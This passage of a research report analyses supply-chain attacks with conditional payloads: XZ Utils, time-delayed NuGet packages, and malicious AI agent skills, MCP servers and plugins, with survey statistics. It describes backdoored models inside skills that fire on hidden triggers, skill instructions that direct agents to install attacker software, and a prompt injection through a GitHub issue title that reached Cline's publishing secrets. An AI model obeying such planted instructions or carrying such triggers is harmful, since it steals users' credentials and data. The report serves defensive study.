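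The analyst can still guess N by trying every plausible value, which is called a dictionary attack and takes at most as many attempts as there are values. Package descriptions on npm are public and a computer can try millions of short phrases quickly, so event-stream's key was easy to find once people knew it came from one. Guessing becomes much harder if the key depends on several values together. Three values with 1,000 candidates each give a billion combinations, which is a manageable number, but 100 million candidates each give 10^24, which is too many to try. Riordan and Schneier make the same comparison between machine names inside one company and those across the whole internet.

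Defenders who have both the program and the environment it was made for can run it there and learn everything it does. Copay's developers had that environment. Encryption also does not hide the code that reads a setting, decrypts a block of data and runs the result. Few harmless plugins need to do that, and npm's advice to treat affected systems as compromised shows that a defender can act on finding such code without knowing what the payload does.

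Attackers could also use encryption in agent skills. *SkillTrojan* (2026) is a laboratory study of skills that contain encrypted fragments of a payload and activate it when an agent combines skills in the usual way. The researchers produced a dataset of more than 3,000 such skills from real templates.

### XZ Utils: tests on the build, the process and the visitor

Many Linux systems include XZ Utils. On Debian, Fedora and several others, the SSH server, which administrators use to log in to a machine remotely, also loads the XZ Utils library. It does so because those systems modify the server to work with another component that needs the library.

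*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how a contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor that checked conditions at three separate times.

The first tests ran during the build, which compiles the source code into a library. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that a script added the backdoor only on 64-bit Linux for Intel-type processors, with a particular compiler and linker, and only when the build was producing a Debian or RPM package. A researcher who compiled the release by hand could therefore get a clean library. Freund thinks the package test was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Part of the script was also in the release archives but not in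 the public repository.

The backdoor checked more conditions when a process loaded the library. Freund observed that the process had to have the name of the SSH server, the language setting had to be present, and certain debugging settings and the variable TERM had to be absent. TERM describes a terminal window, so it is normally set when a person starts a program by hand but may not be set when the system starts it in the background. On Freund's machine, asking the SSH server for its help text took about 0.5 seconds under the backdoor's conditions and about 0.01 seconds with TERM set. Securelist's *XZ backdoor story*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, also describes a kill switch that stopped the backdoor if a particular environment variable was present.

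Ordinary logins still worked on a server that met all these conditions. The backdoor waited for hidden commands at the start of an SSH session. Techzine's *Makers of infamous xz backdoor cleverly managed to cover their tracks* reports that it used a public key stored in the program to decrypt and verify what it received. Only someone with the attacker's matching private key could send a valid command, so a defender cannot meet this remote-signal condition by trying different inputs.

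Freund, who wrote in his disclosure that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor through its side effects. Over several weeks, he had noticed errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, and SSH logins that used a lot of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library, up from 0.3 seconds before. The extra time came from the backdoor searching tables of function names in memory, which it did only after its environment tests had succeeded.

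Others had seen signs of the backdoor earlier, when Valgrind errors appeared on Red Hat's systems on 4 March. Four days later Jia Tan published a supposed fix, and then released version 5.6.1 with a modified backdoor. Because a trusted maintainer had given an innocent explanation for the errors, the backdoor went undiscovered for another three weeks.

Freund privately notified Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the first backdoored release, and published his findings a day later. By then, the affected versions had reached mainly test and pre-release editions of Linux. The backdoor is listed as CVE-2024-3094, with the maximum severity score of 10. According to the timeline, Red Hat assigned that identifier on 28 March, before the public announcement.

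### The backdoor in container images

A year later, the backdoor was still available in ready-made software. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (12 August 2025) reports that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, a public site for container images, contained the backdoored library. The library had also spread to later images, because developers build new images on top of existing ones. Including these, Binarly found more than 35 affected images. In four cases, the affected image was the newest version available.

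The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has almost 12 million repositories and offers no way to find the images built from a given base, so it was a hand-compiled list of likely repositories that Binarly checked. Binarly looked only at Debian base images and images built directly on them.

Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 base images. According to The Hacker News (2025), the maintainers replied that they had deliberately kept them as a "historical curiosity", because the conditions for an attack are extremely unlikely in a container. Their point about the risk is fair, because the container would need to run an SSH server, which containers rarely do, and the holder of the attacker's key would need to be able to reach it over the network. Binarly accepts that the practical impact is limited and that users should choose current images, but objects to leaving a backdoor publicly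 available.

The two sides disagree about how to treat a payload whose condition is almost never true. Binarly's advice seems safer for someone building an MCP server, who may not know how others will later run the image. Unlike flatmap-stream in September 2018, these images should also be caught by a lookup, because the vulnerability record exists and Debian's package manager records the library's version inside the image. The images persisted because people kept them or built on them without checking.

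### Packages with dates years ahead

Between 2023 and 2024, a user with the alias shanhai666 published 12 packages on NuGet, the registry for .NET. Three were harmless. The other nine contained a payload of about 20 lines among thousands of lines of useful code, mostly for working with databases. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes what the security company Socket found in them.

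Each time an application ran a database query through one of these packages, the malicious code compared the current date with a stored one. The stored date was 8 August 2027 in one package for Microsoft's SQL Server, and 29 November 2028 in another SQL Server variant and the packages for other databases. Until that date, the query ran normally. Afterwards, each query would have about a 20% chance of triggering code that shut down the whole application without recording an error.

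These packages show how malicious code can run at every call but cause harm only at some. The test ran at every query from the first day, but its condition would not be met for years. The random draw is a second condition that makes the failures look like unrelated crashes. It would not keep an affected application running for long. At 20% per query, an application crashes at the fifth query on average, and its chance of surviving 20 queries is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Pandya estimates that an online shop with 100 queries a minute would crash in around three seconds.

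The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, reversed the date test. It imitated a well-known library for controlling industrial machines, and included a complete, unmodified copy of that library so that it worked as expected. From installation until 6 June 2028, it could shut down the program whenever the program connected to a machine, again with a probability of about 20%. It also sabotaged commands to the machines, but only after a delay. The code looked for an encrypted start date in the application's settings, but the package did not include one, so the code instead waited a random 30 to 90 minutes after the program started. After that, about 80% of the affected write commands failed while appearing to succeed. A developer who tried the package for ten minutes might see a crash but would see the commands work.

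Socket reported the packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025. They had been available for between ten months and almost three years, and people had downloaded them 9,488 times. They were still online when Pandya's article appeared the next day, but SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports their later removal. Pandya's article gives no CVE for the packages, which is consistent with the CVE program's ban on identifiers for general-purpose malicious code. The ban's exception for modified products fits XZ Utils much better than packages that were malicious from the start.

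The database packages were designed to cause crashes after dates that had not yet arrived, so nobody could have found them from those crashes. Somebody had to examine the code to find them. Socket's AI scanner flagged Sharp7Extend for its code and its imitation of a trusted name. Dates written plainly in the code are relatively easy to find once a person or a tool looks for them, but the delay makes a later investigation harder. Pandya points out that developers who installed a package in 2024 may have changed jobs by the time it causes a crash, and nobody may remember why the application uses it.

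People found the malicious code in event-stream because of an outdated function call, in XZ Utils because of a half-second delay, and in the NuGet packages through code analysis. None of these discoveries started with a victim noticing the intended harm. Since all three attacks were discovered, they don't indicate how long a more careful attacker would stay undetected.

### Conditions in a skill's instructions

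A conditional payload in an agent skill can be written as plain instructions, without any code. A SKILL.md file can tell the agent to do something extra in certain situations, such as sending a copy of any contract it drafts to an outside address. The model checks the condition itself, so it can apply a loose one like "any contract", which would be hard to write as an exact rule in code. It may also misjudge the condition or refuse the instruction, which makes the payload less predictable than a program.

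A reviewer can at least read a skill's instructions, but they may not contain the whole attack. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker can spread malicious behaviour across a skill's instructions, scripts, configuration and other files, so that no single file reveals all of it. The instructions might describe a condition in innocent terms while a script contains the action. A reviewer who checks the two separately could pass both.

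### Conditions in a model's weights

Some skills include their own small machine-learning model, for example to classify text. The skill's script passes the request to this model and uses the answer. The model's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and a person cannot read a rule from them as they can from code.

Tie and colleagues tested whether an attacker could put a trigger condition into such a model. In their skills, the bundled model scored each request's parameters. The skill did its normal job unless the score was above a threshold, in which case it ran a hidden action. The researchers had trained the model to give high scores only to chosen combinations of parameter values, where each value looked ordinary by itself.

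The experiments used eight openly available language models from five families, including Qwen2.5, Phi and Yi, with between 494 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The benchmark had 13 skills for tasks like summarizing text, eight with a trigger and five as controls. The evaluation used 396 requests that matched a trigger and 571 that did not, including some near matches.

With the manipulated models, matching requests set off the hidden action in 97.5% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model and averaged over the eight skills, while no request set it off with clean models. In the five skills reported in detail, the share of non-matching requests that the skill handled normally fell from 100% by at most 4.2 percentage points, and it did not fall at all in more than half of the combinations of model and skill. Good performance on ordinary requests is therefore poor evidence that a skill's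 model is safe.

Small changes in wording did not reliably prevent the hidden action. With the smallest model, the attack's average success rate was 98.9% on unchanged requests, 95.4% after the researchers swapped a tenth of the words, and 80.7% after they introduced typing errors at a rate of 10%. A defender who lightly garbled every request would therefore stop some attacks, but most would still work.

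Tie and colleagues measured these rates by running their skills in a simulation based on the AI agent OpenClaw, with English triggers and a harmless action that only wrote a marker file. They did not test larger models, several real agent products, or any defence. The success rates show that a small model can learn such a condition very well, but they provide little evidence about whether a skill like this would get past a marketplace's review or a company's security team.

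A reviewer would probably still have something to find. The weights hide when the action happens, but the skill still has to contain the action and a branch in the script that leads to it. A reviewer who sees that the script reads access keys when the model gives a high score doesn't need to know which requests get one. An encrypted payload can hide the action as well. The model is also large for a skill that tidies up notes. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest one in the study takes up about a gigabyte.

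In the worst case, one skill with the smallest model set off the hidden action by mistake on about one in 24 non-matching requests. A defender who monitored the skill's files during ordinary work might notice this, though it would probably happen less often in practice because the researchers deliberately included requests that almost matched.

Tie and colleagues conclude that platforms should review skills with bundled models differently from simple tool wrappers, by checking where the model came from, probing its behaviour and monitoring it while it runs. That seems reasonable even without evidence of real attacks of this kind, because a code review covers only part of such a skill.

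### Conditions on a remote server

A remote MCP server can check the trigger condition entirely on the publisher's machines. Besides the arguments and the client's name, the server may have access to the caller's account and network address. The publisher could run a payload for one customer and give everyone else normal service. The user would have no condition, encrypted data or weights to examine.

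A local plugin can get part of the same effect by querying a server to determine whether to proceed. Its code contains the request and a way to act on the response, but the rule that determines the response is on the server, where the publisher can change it at any time without releasing an update. A plugin that is harmless when reviewed could therefore become harmful later without any change to its files. Ou and colleagues' auditing system examines skill packages before they run, and they explicitly exclude behaviour that exists only at runtime.

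## Which attacks on AI tool plugins have been documented?

Security researchers and software maintainers have described eight attacks from September 2025 to November 2026 in enough detail to show when the harmful code ran. Five involved AI tool plugins, and the other three involved an AI agent or packages for building agents. In most cases, the code ran whenever somebody installed, started or used the software, and in no case did it run only when a tool received particular arguments.

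Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell products for detecting such attacks. Their descriptions of the code are fairly reliable because competitors can examine the same files. Their damage estimates are less reliable because the companies have a commercial reason to make an attack sound large and usually know only how often people downloaded the software.

### postmark-mcp copied every email

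Postmark, an email delivery service, had an official MCP server on GitHub but had not released it on npm. In September 2025, a developer with the username phanpak copied the code and published it on npm under the official project's name, postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package.

The security company Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 contained one additional line of code, which blind-copied every email to the developer's own address. This was a call-time payload, meaning it ran whenever an assistant used the tool. The email still reached its intended recipient and the tool reported success, so neither the user nor the model had a reason to suspect anything.

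The 15 clean versions of postmark-mcp seem to have appeared within about two days. According to The Hacker News, phanpak uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. A 29 September copy of *postmark-mcp v1.0.9*, from the security company ReversingLabs, gives that version's age as 14 days, which also points to 15 September. Koi describes a trusted tool that became malicious after 15 good versions and warns that such a tool can be "completely legitimate for months", but the dates don't support this for postmark-mcp. The long version history may have made the package look established, but few people can have relied on it for long before it became malicious.

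The malicious version was public for about eight days before anyone warned users. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* says Koi published its findings on a Thursday, which would be 25 September. Koi's automated system had flagged the change in the package's behaviour. Koi says it did so as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced the copying, which would mean the public warning came more than a week after detection.

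When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept sending out emails until users uninstalled them.

The package had 1,643 downloads in total. Press reports also gave much larger numbers for stolen emails, which come from an estimate by Koi:

1. The package had 1,500 downloads a week.
2. Perhaps 20% of these were in active use, which gives 300 organizations.
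3. Each organization probably sent 10 to 50 emails a day, so the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

Koi presents this estimate as a guess, and only the first number is a measurement. The second step also treats each download as a separate organization, although one company can download a package many times, such as during automated builds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeats the figure of 300 but starts with 15,000 users, 20% of which would be 3,000. None of these reports gives a count of stolen emails or names a victim.

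Snyk's advisory lists no CVE. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dated early on 26 September, says the postmark-mcp package "turned malicious in v1.0.16". ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp v1.0.18* clearly shows the difference between malware and vulnerabilities. It fails this later version for malware that analysts had confirmed, but also reports "No known vulnerabilities detected".

### The MemTensor plugin ran at start-up and at each memory recall

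MemTensor publishes MemOS, an open-source memory system for language models and agents. It also publishes an npm plugin that connects MemOS to OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. Zanki (2026) reported for the security company Socket that both this plugin and the MemOS package on PyPI contained malware (*MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*).

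The attacker released three malicious versions of the plugin and one of the Python package. SC Media reports that the npm versions came from an account that had published legitimate releases before. However, they lacked the reference to the source code that the project's automated release process normally adds. Socket concluded that somebody had probably taken over the account.

The malware was a program called sckit, with versions for Linux, macOS and Windows. It searched for passwords and access keys for services such as GitHub, AWS and Slack. Socket found text in the file suggesting that the malware could also use stolen publishing tokens to release infected versions of other packages, but did not report seeing it do so.

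In the OpenClaw plugin, sckit ran when the assistant's gateway (the background service that connects its parts) started. It ran again at each memory recall, which happens when a user submits a prompt. The plugin also exposed the prompts to the attacker. A script that ran only at installation could have stolen the access keys but not the prompts users typed afterwards. The malware in the Python package ran as soon as a program imported the package.

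The attacker published the malicious versions early on 23 September 2026, and Zanki's report appeared the same morning. It is not known how many people were affected. MemOS had about 11,500 stars on GitHub, but a star only shows that someone bookmarked the project. SC Media's report mentions no CVE or advisory number, and lists the last safe versions as 0.1.20 on npm and 2.0.33 on PyPI.

### Microsoft's agent-framework ran malware whenever Python started

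On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, as official releases on PyPI (1.26.1 and 1.26.2). Agent Framework is not a plugin, but malicious code in such a toolkit can reach every agent built with it. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* reports that nobody has explained how the attacker got permission to publish. The attacker still had that permission after PyPI quarantined the first version, and used it to upload the second.

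The payload collected access keys from configuration files and environment variables, including those of up to 300 other running processes. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services. The security company StepSecurity notes that the code only attempted these requests, and there is no confirmation that any service granted one.

The malware used a file that Python processes automatically whenever it starts. Starting any Python program in the same environment therefore ran the malicious code, even if the developer never imported the framework. This complicates the clean-up, because pip, the usual tool for removing Python packages, is itself a Python program. StepSecurity advises isolating an affected machine before running Python or pip again.

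The framework kept working normally because both versions used Microsoft's genuine core package. In the second version, the attacker restored Microsoft's original initialization file and moved the harmful code to a separate start-up file, which made the change harder to spot.

StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket detected the malicious versions. OX reports that the package has 192,534 downloads a month, but that number covers all versions and is a poor measure of how many people installed the malicious ones before the quarantine. Help Net Security does not mention a CVE.

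### Cline installed another agent without asking

Cline is an AI coding agent with a command-line version on npm. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) traces it to an AI system that the team set up in December 2025 to sort bug reports on GitHub. The system used the language model Claude and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could put instructions to the model in the title of a bug report and, through further steps, reach the secrets that Cline used for publishing.

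The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this problem privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not address it until he published it on 9 February. The team then removed the system within 30 minutes and started replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0.

The new version differed from an earlier one only in its version number and an installation script. The script installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. It ran once, during installation, whether or not the user ever started Cline.

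Version 2.3.0 was the current release for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged it after 14 minutes. Earlier releases came from an automated process and carried a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. Version 2.3.0 came from a user account and had none. Plate (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, credits Khan with the first report.

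People downloaded the version about 4,000 times. This is one of the few cases with some independent evidence of what happened on users' machines. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

The sources disagree about how dangerous this was. Likhith calls OpenClaw a dangerous payload because it can run commands, read access keys and keep running in the background after a restart. Rizwan calls the payload benign and says no malicious code reached anyone. Plate also rates the impact as low, because the script did not install or start OpenClaw's background service. Plate's assessment seems right for this release, since most of the dangers Likhith describes require OpenClaw to be running. But the attacker could have used the same script to install anything.

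The advisories disagree in the same way. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the GitHub advisory, rates the incident low severity and describes OpenClaw as not malicious. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) is titled "Malicious code in cline (npm)". A company that hides low-severity alerts could therefore miss the release or see an urgent malware warning, depending on which record its scanner uses. The GitHub advisory lists no CVE and appeared on 19 February, two days after Cline published a clean version.

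A smaller attack with an installation script involved an actual MCP server. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package called mcp-server-postgres, which imitated the official MCP server for the PostgreSQL database. The attacker registered the official package's name without its publisher prefix. Every time somebody installed the imitation, an installation script sent details such as the machine's name to an outside server. The advisory, dated 9 June 2026, lists no CVE.

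### ClawHub skills asked users to install the malware themselves

ClawHub is a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). Attackers uploaded hundreds of skills that looked like cryptocurrency tools, YouTube downloaders or updaters.

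Koi identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign. The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program first. On Windows, the program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, the steps installed Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

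The malware ran when somebody followed the skill's set-up steps. It was hosted on other websites, and the skill only contained directions to it, so a scan of the skill's files for known malware would have found little. A careful reader, however, might have wondered why a tool for summarizing videos needed an unknown program.

OpenSourceMalware, a community that tracks malicious packages, dates the first 28 skills to 27–29 January and another 386 to 31 January to 2 February. Its researcher Paul McCarty and Koi's Oren Yomtov investigated the marketplace separately. Yomtov used an OpenClaw assistant to help audit every skill. Their totals differ, but both describe the same campaign and the same server behind it.

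Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that most of the malicious skills were still available after McCarty contacted the OpenClaw team several times. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told McCarty that he had too much else to do. OpenClaw later added a way for users to report skills.

The most popular malicious publisher's skills had almost 7,000 downloads. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a smaller case, a skill with nearly 100 installations. These figures probably overstate the number of victims, because a downloaded skill did no harm until somebody followed its instructions. The reports mention no CVE. Koi and OpenSourceMalware keep their own records of malicious skills, but a scanner that looks up packages on npm or PyPI would not necessarily use them.

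A few of Koi's 341 skills worked differently. Two skills for the prediction market Polymarket had a working search function that contained a harmful command. Each time a user searched for a market, the skill contacted the attacker's server, which could then take control of the machine. Somebody who tested only the other functions would have missed this payload, but a single search with any search terms would have triggered it.

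### Cloned skills on skills.sh became malicious later

The cloud company Vercel runs skills.sh, a public registry of agent skills. In July 2026, an attacker used it to distribute copies of the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how the attacker did this.

1. On 2 July, the attacker registered a web domain and a GitHub organization with names close to Paperclip's, and copied the project's source code.
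2. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, and one had 2,264 installs. They were still harmless.
3. On 6 July, the attacker added harmful code to the copied Paperclip server, but left the skills alone.
4. On 11 July, the attacker added malicious set-up instructions to the skills.
5. On 30 July, the attacker also added a script that ran when somebody installed the copied version of Paperclip.

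The instructions told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server, and described the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported one. The program searched 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine and collected access keys, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools.

The harmful instructions were in a separate set-up file. The main skill files described ordinary tasks and told the agent to open the set-up file only if Paperclip needed to be installed or started. A reviewer who read only the main files would have found no harmful command. An agent on a machine where Paperclip was already running might never have opened the set-up file.

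The code in the copied server instead ran when somebody used the server to list, open or create a company in Paperclip. After running once in a folder, it left a marker file and did nothing further there. A defender who noticed a strange connection and repeated the operation in the same folder would not have seen the connection again.

The malicious skills were available for about three weeks. Zenity Labs found them late on 1 August while running large numbers of skills in an isolated environment, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. The same attacker had also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Other researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour, and OSV published an advisory for each. Meanwhile, the skills stayed on a list of popular downloads. One campaign is limited evidence, but it suggests that researchers were watching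 PyPI much more closely than skill registries.

The skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total, but Zenity Labs stresses that this does not represent 1.7 million users. The total combines the install counts of several skills, some with nearly 300,000 each, so a person who installed the whole set was counted several times. It also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still harmless.

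People can inflate such counters too. Infosecurity Magazine mentions that the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly inflated the counter of a test skill for OpenClaw, which led many users to download the skill. It is unknown whether anyone did this on skills.sh. Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were, and names no CVE or advisory for the skills themselves.

### PromptMink put the malware in a second package

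*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that ReversingLabs calls PromptMink and attributes to Famous Chollima, a hacking group with links to North Korea. The attackers published two kinds of packages, mostly on npm. The first kind offered cryptocurrency functions to attract users and contained no malware itself, but its dependencies included one or a few malicious packages of the second kind among many well-known ones.

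This arrangement let the attackers replace a malicious package without starting again. On 7 October 2025, npm removed the malicious package @hash-validator/v2. The attackers re-released its code the same day under the name @validate-sdk/v2, then updated the clean package to use it. The clean package kept its name and reputation, and the replacement needed a new advisory.

The attackers presented the functions in @validate-sdk/v2 as tools for encoding and checking data. When an application used them, the functions searched its folders for files that often contain passwords and keys, and sent those files to the attackers. Later versions could steal whole software projects. In March 2026, one version also added the attackers' SSH key to Linux machines, which would let them log in remotely. On Windows and macOS it only stole files, so a researcher who tested it on a Mac would have discovered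 the theft but not the remote access.

ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of the package since October 2025, but the attackers kept using it for months. Its entry in the ecosyste.ms index of open-source packages, *@validate-sdk/v2*, lists 20 versions, the last from 25 March 2026. The security company Panther found nine new packages from the wider campaign in the first eight days of May.

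An earlier copy of the package's ecosyste.ms entry shows only 153 downloads in a month and no dependent packages, though Pezo found at least one. The entry also shows 23,756 GitHub stars, but these belong to validator.js, a popular project whose repository the attackers had listed as the package's source code.

Pezo found two projects that used the attackers' packages, and AI agents were involved in both. In January 2026, a bot called Zora wrote that one of the clean-looking packages had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. In February, the developers of a trading agent added the same package in a code change that listed the language model Claude Opus as co-author. Pezo argues that the attackers have fooled coding agents more successfully than people. That may be true, since the packages' documentation seems designed to match what an agent would look for, but two examples are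 too few to compare agents with human developers.

Pezo gives no CVE for the campaign, which included 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

### How many of the payloads were conditional

In two of the eight attacks, part of the payload took effect only under certain conditions. In the skills.sh campaign, the agent opened the malicious instructions only if Paperclip needed to be set up or started, and the code in the copied server ran only once per folder. In PromptMink, one version installed the SSH key only on Linux. Unlike the code in event-stream and the NuGet packages, neither attack singled out a particular victim or waited for a date.

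| Activation point | Attack | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Cline CLI 2.3.0 | None |
| Installation | mcp-server-postgres | None |
| Set-up steps in a skill's documentation | ClawHub, 335 skills | None |
| Set-up steps, installation, or one of three operations | skills.sh clones | Paperclip needs setting up or starting; once per folder for the three operations |
| Every start of Python | Microsoft agent-framework | None |
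| Gateway start and every memory recall | MemTensor's OpenClaw plugin | None |
| Use of the package by an application | PromptMink | Linux only, for the SSH key in one version |
| Every market search | ClawHub, two Polymarket skills | None |
| Every email | postmark-mcp | None |

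## How common are malicious plugins, and how many wait for a condition?

In most surveys of public skill registries, researchers confirmed well under 1% of skills as malicious. The highest confirmed rate was about 2%. The rate varies a lot with the registry and the method. None of these surveys measured how many malicious skills run their harmful code only under certain conditions, and a test that runs each skill briefly is likely to miss many of these skills.

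### From 98,380 skills to 157

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the community sites skillsmp.com and skills.rest. They narrowed these down in three stages.

| Stage | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

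The first stage searched each skill for 14 patterns, such as code that reads access keys or downloads and runs a script. The language model GPT-5.2 also checked the instructions for things like orders to ignore the user.

The researchers then ran each of the 4,287 candidate skills in an isolated container with a 60-second limit. The container held fake access keys, and monitoring tools recorded network traffic, system calls and file changes. They invoked each skill three to five times with different inputs. Some inputs came from the skill's documentation, and GPT-5.2 wrote others to cover a typical request, an unusual one and a hostile one. A skill went on to manual review if, for example, it sent a fake key to an outside address or contacted a server that its documentation did not mention.

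Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 of these skills. They read the logs and the code, compared the documentation with what each skill had done, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. A skill counted as malicious only if both rated it at least 2, meaning "probable". They did not confirm 605 of the skills as malicious. Most of these were harmless tools with security functions, such as password managers, and a smaller number had dormant or incomplete code that did nothing harmful during the run.

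The sites have since removed or delisted all 157 skills. Liu and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation, but it is fairly weak evidence, since a site loses little by removing a skill that researchers have reported.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54.1%. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, but all contained the same 26 lines of text. These lines included a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the machine, but the skills installed a script from the attacker's server. Without this publisher, the rate would have been 72 in 98,295, or about 0.07%. The rate per skill therefore depends heavily on whether one busy attacker is active when researchers collect their data.

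The rate also excludes any malicious skills that the pattern search missed. The researchers classed the other 94,093 skills as likely benign and checked only a small sample of them, to get 150 harmless examples for a test set. Even if a random sample of 150 contains no malicious skills, the true rate could be as high as about 2%, 12 times the reported rate.

At a rate of 0.16%, somebody who installs 20 skills picked at random from these sites has about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. Real users don't pick at random, so their risk could be higher or lower, depending on how popular the malicious skills are. When the researchers repeated the collection later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills, or about 1.2 million.

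### Conditional triggers in the confirmed skills

Liu and colleagues also found that 115 of the 157 malicious skills had at least one behaviour that a reader could not infer from the skill's public description. Connections to undocumented addresses made up 47.2% of these behaviours, and conditional triggers made up 18.4%.

The 18.4% is a share of undocumented behaviours, not of malicious skills. The share of malicious skills that wait for a condition can't be calculated without the total number of behaviours or a count of the skills with a trigger. It can't exceed 73%, because 42 of the 157 malicious skills had no undocumented behaviour. If each of the other 115 had exactly one, 18.4% would be about 21 skills, or 13% of the 157. But some must have had more than one, because the published percentages don't work out to whole numbers of skills out of 115.

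One conditional skill in the paper, called Stealth Ops, downloads a second payload only if it has administrator rights, the machine's name suggests a production system, and it is outside working hours. Two others do nothing until they receive a codeword through Claude Code's hooks, which are commands the coding agent runs automatically at certain points in its work.

The reviewers could confirm a skill only if it behaved suspiciously in the container. Stealth Ops and the two codeword skills must therefore have done something else suspicious during the test, or their conditions were met in the container. A skill that waited for the same conditions but was otherwise harmless would probably not be among the 157.

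The 60-second limit misses payloads that wait longer to act. One confirmed skill tried to give the attacker control of the machine every 30 seconds, often enough to be seen within the limit. The .NET package Sharp7Extend would have passed this part of the test because it waited at least 30 minutes before sabotaging any commands.

### The 413 unconfirmed candidates

To estimate how many malicious skills they had missed, Liu and colleagues took a random sample of 413 from the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. Two researchers reviewed each candidate and sorted it into one of three groups.

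- 93.2%, or about 385 skills, had dormant triggers that did not fire within 60 seconds. Some waited for a time or for a particular kind of machine, and others needed several sessions.
- 4.9%, or about 20, were legitimate security tools.
- 1.9%, or about 8, were attacks that the test had missed because they store a payload in one session and run it in a later one.

The paper's appendix calls the first group "dormant malware". If this label were right for all of them, the candidates would include about 3,850 more malicious skills. Adding these and the missed attacks would raise the rate from 0.16% to about 4.2% of all skills.

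The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that these skills contain a condition and that the test did not meet it. Harmless software has conditions too, and the sandbox could not show what the conditional code does because that code did not run. The researchers counted a skill among the 157 only if somebody had observed the harmful behaviour, and matching a suspicious pattern was not enough. The skills with dormant triggers do not meet this standard.

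Another appendix is also more cautious than the label, stating that the number of dormant threats among the 4,130 is unknown. The three groups also don't fit well with the earlier manual review. Most of the 605 skills that reviewers rejected were harmless tools, and these alone would make up more than 7% of the 4,130, yet only 4.9% of the sample were legitimate tools. Chance could explain this gap, but it is harder to explain why the sample has no group for ordinary skills that matched a pattern by accident, such as a weather skill that reads its own access key.

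The share of malicious skills that the test caught depends heavily on the interpretation. If only the 1.9% are malicious, the researchers found two thirds of the malicious skills and missed about 78 among the candidates. If the dormant triggers are all malicious too, the share found falls to about 4%. The true figure could be anywhere in between. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring skills for longer and under more varied conditions. This would help, but somebody would still need to judge what each skill does once its trigger fires.

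### A survey that did not run the skills

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 150,108 skills from seven registries without running them. The tool finds sensitive operations, such as reading a file or sending data to a server, in a skill's instructions, scripts and settings. It then traces how data could move between these operations, and a language model judges whether the combination looks malicious.

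One example is a skill presented as a troubleshooting aid. Its instructions have the agent prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, its settings add the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads everything. Each file looks fairly ordinary by itself, and the theft becomes clear only when the tool connects them.

The tool flagged 620 skills. Two researchers reviewed all of them, a third settled disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of all skills in the study. The rates below for individual registries are slightly too low because their totals include duplicates that the researchers later removed.

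| Registry | Skills collected | Flagged | Confirmed | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 252 | 230 | 0.61% |
| Skills.rest | 9,643 | 112 | 58 | 0.60% |
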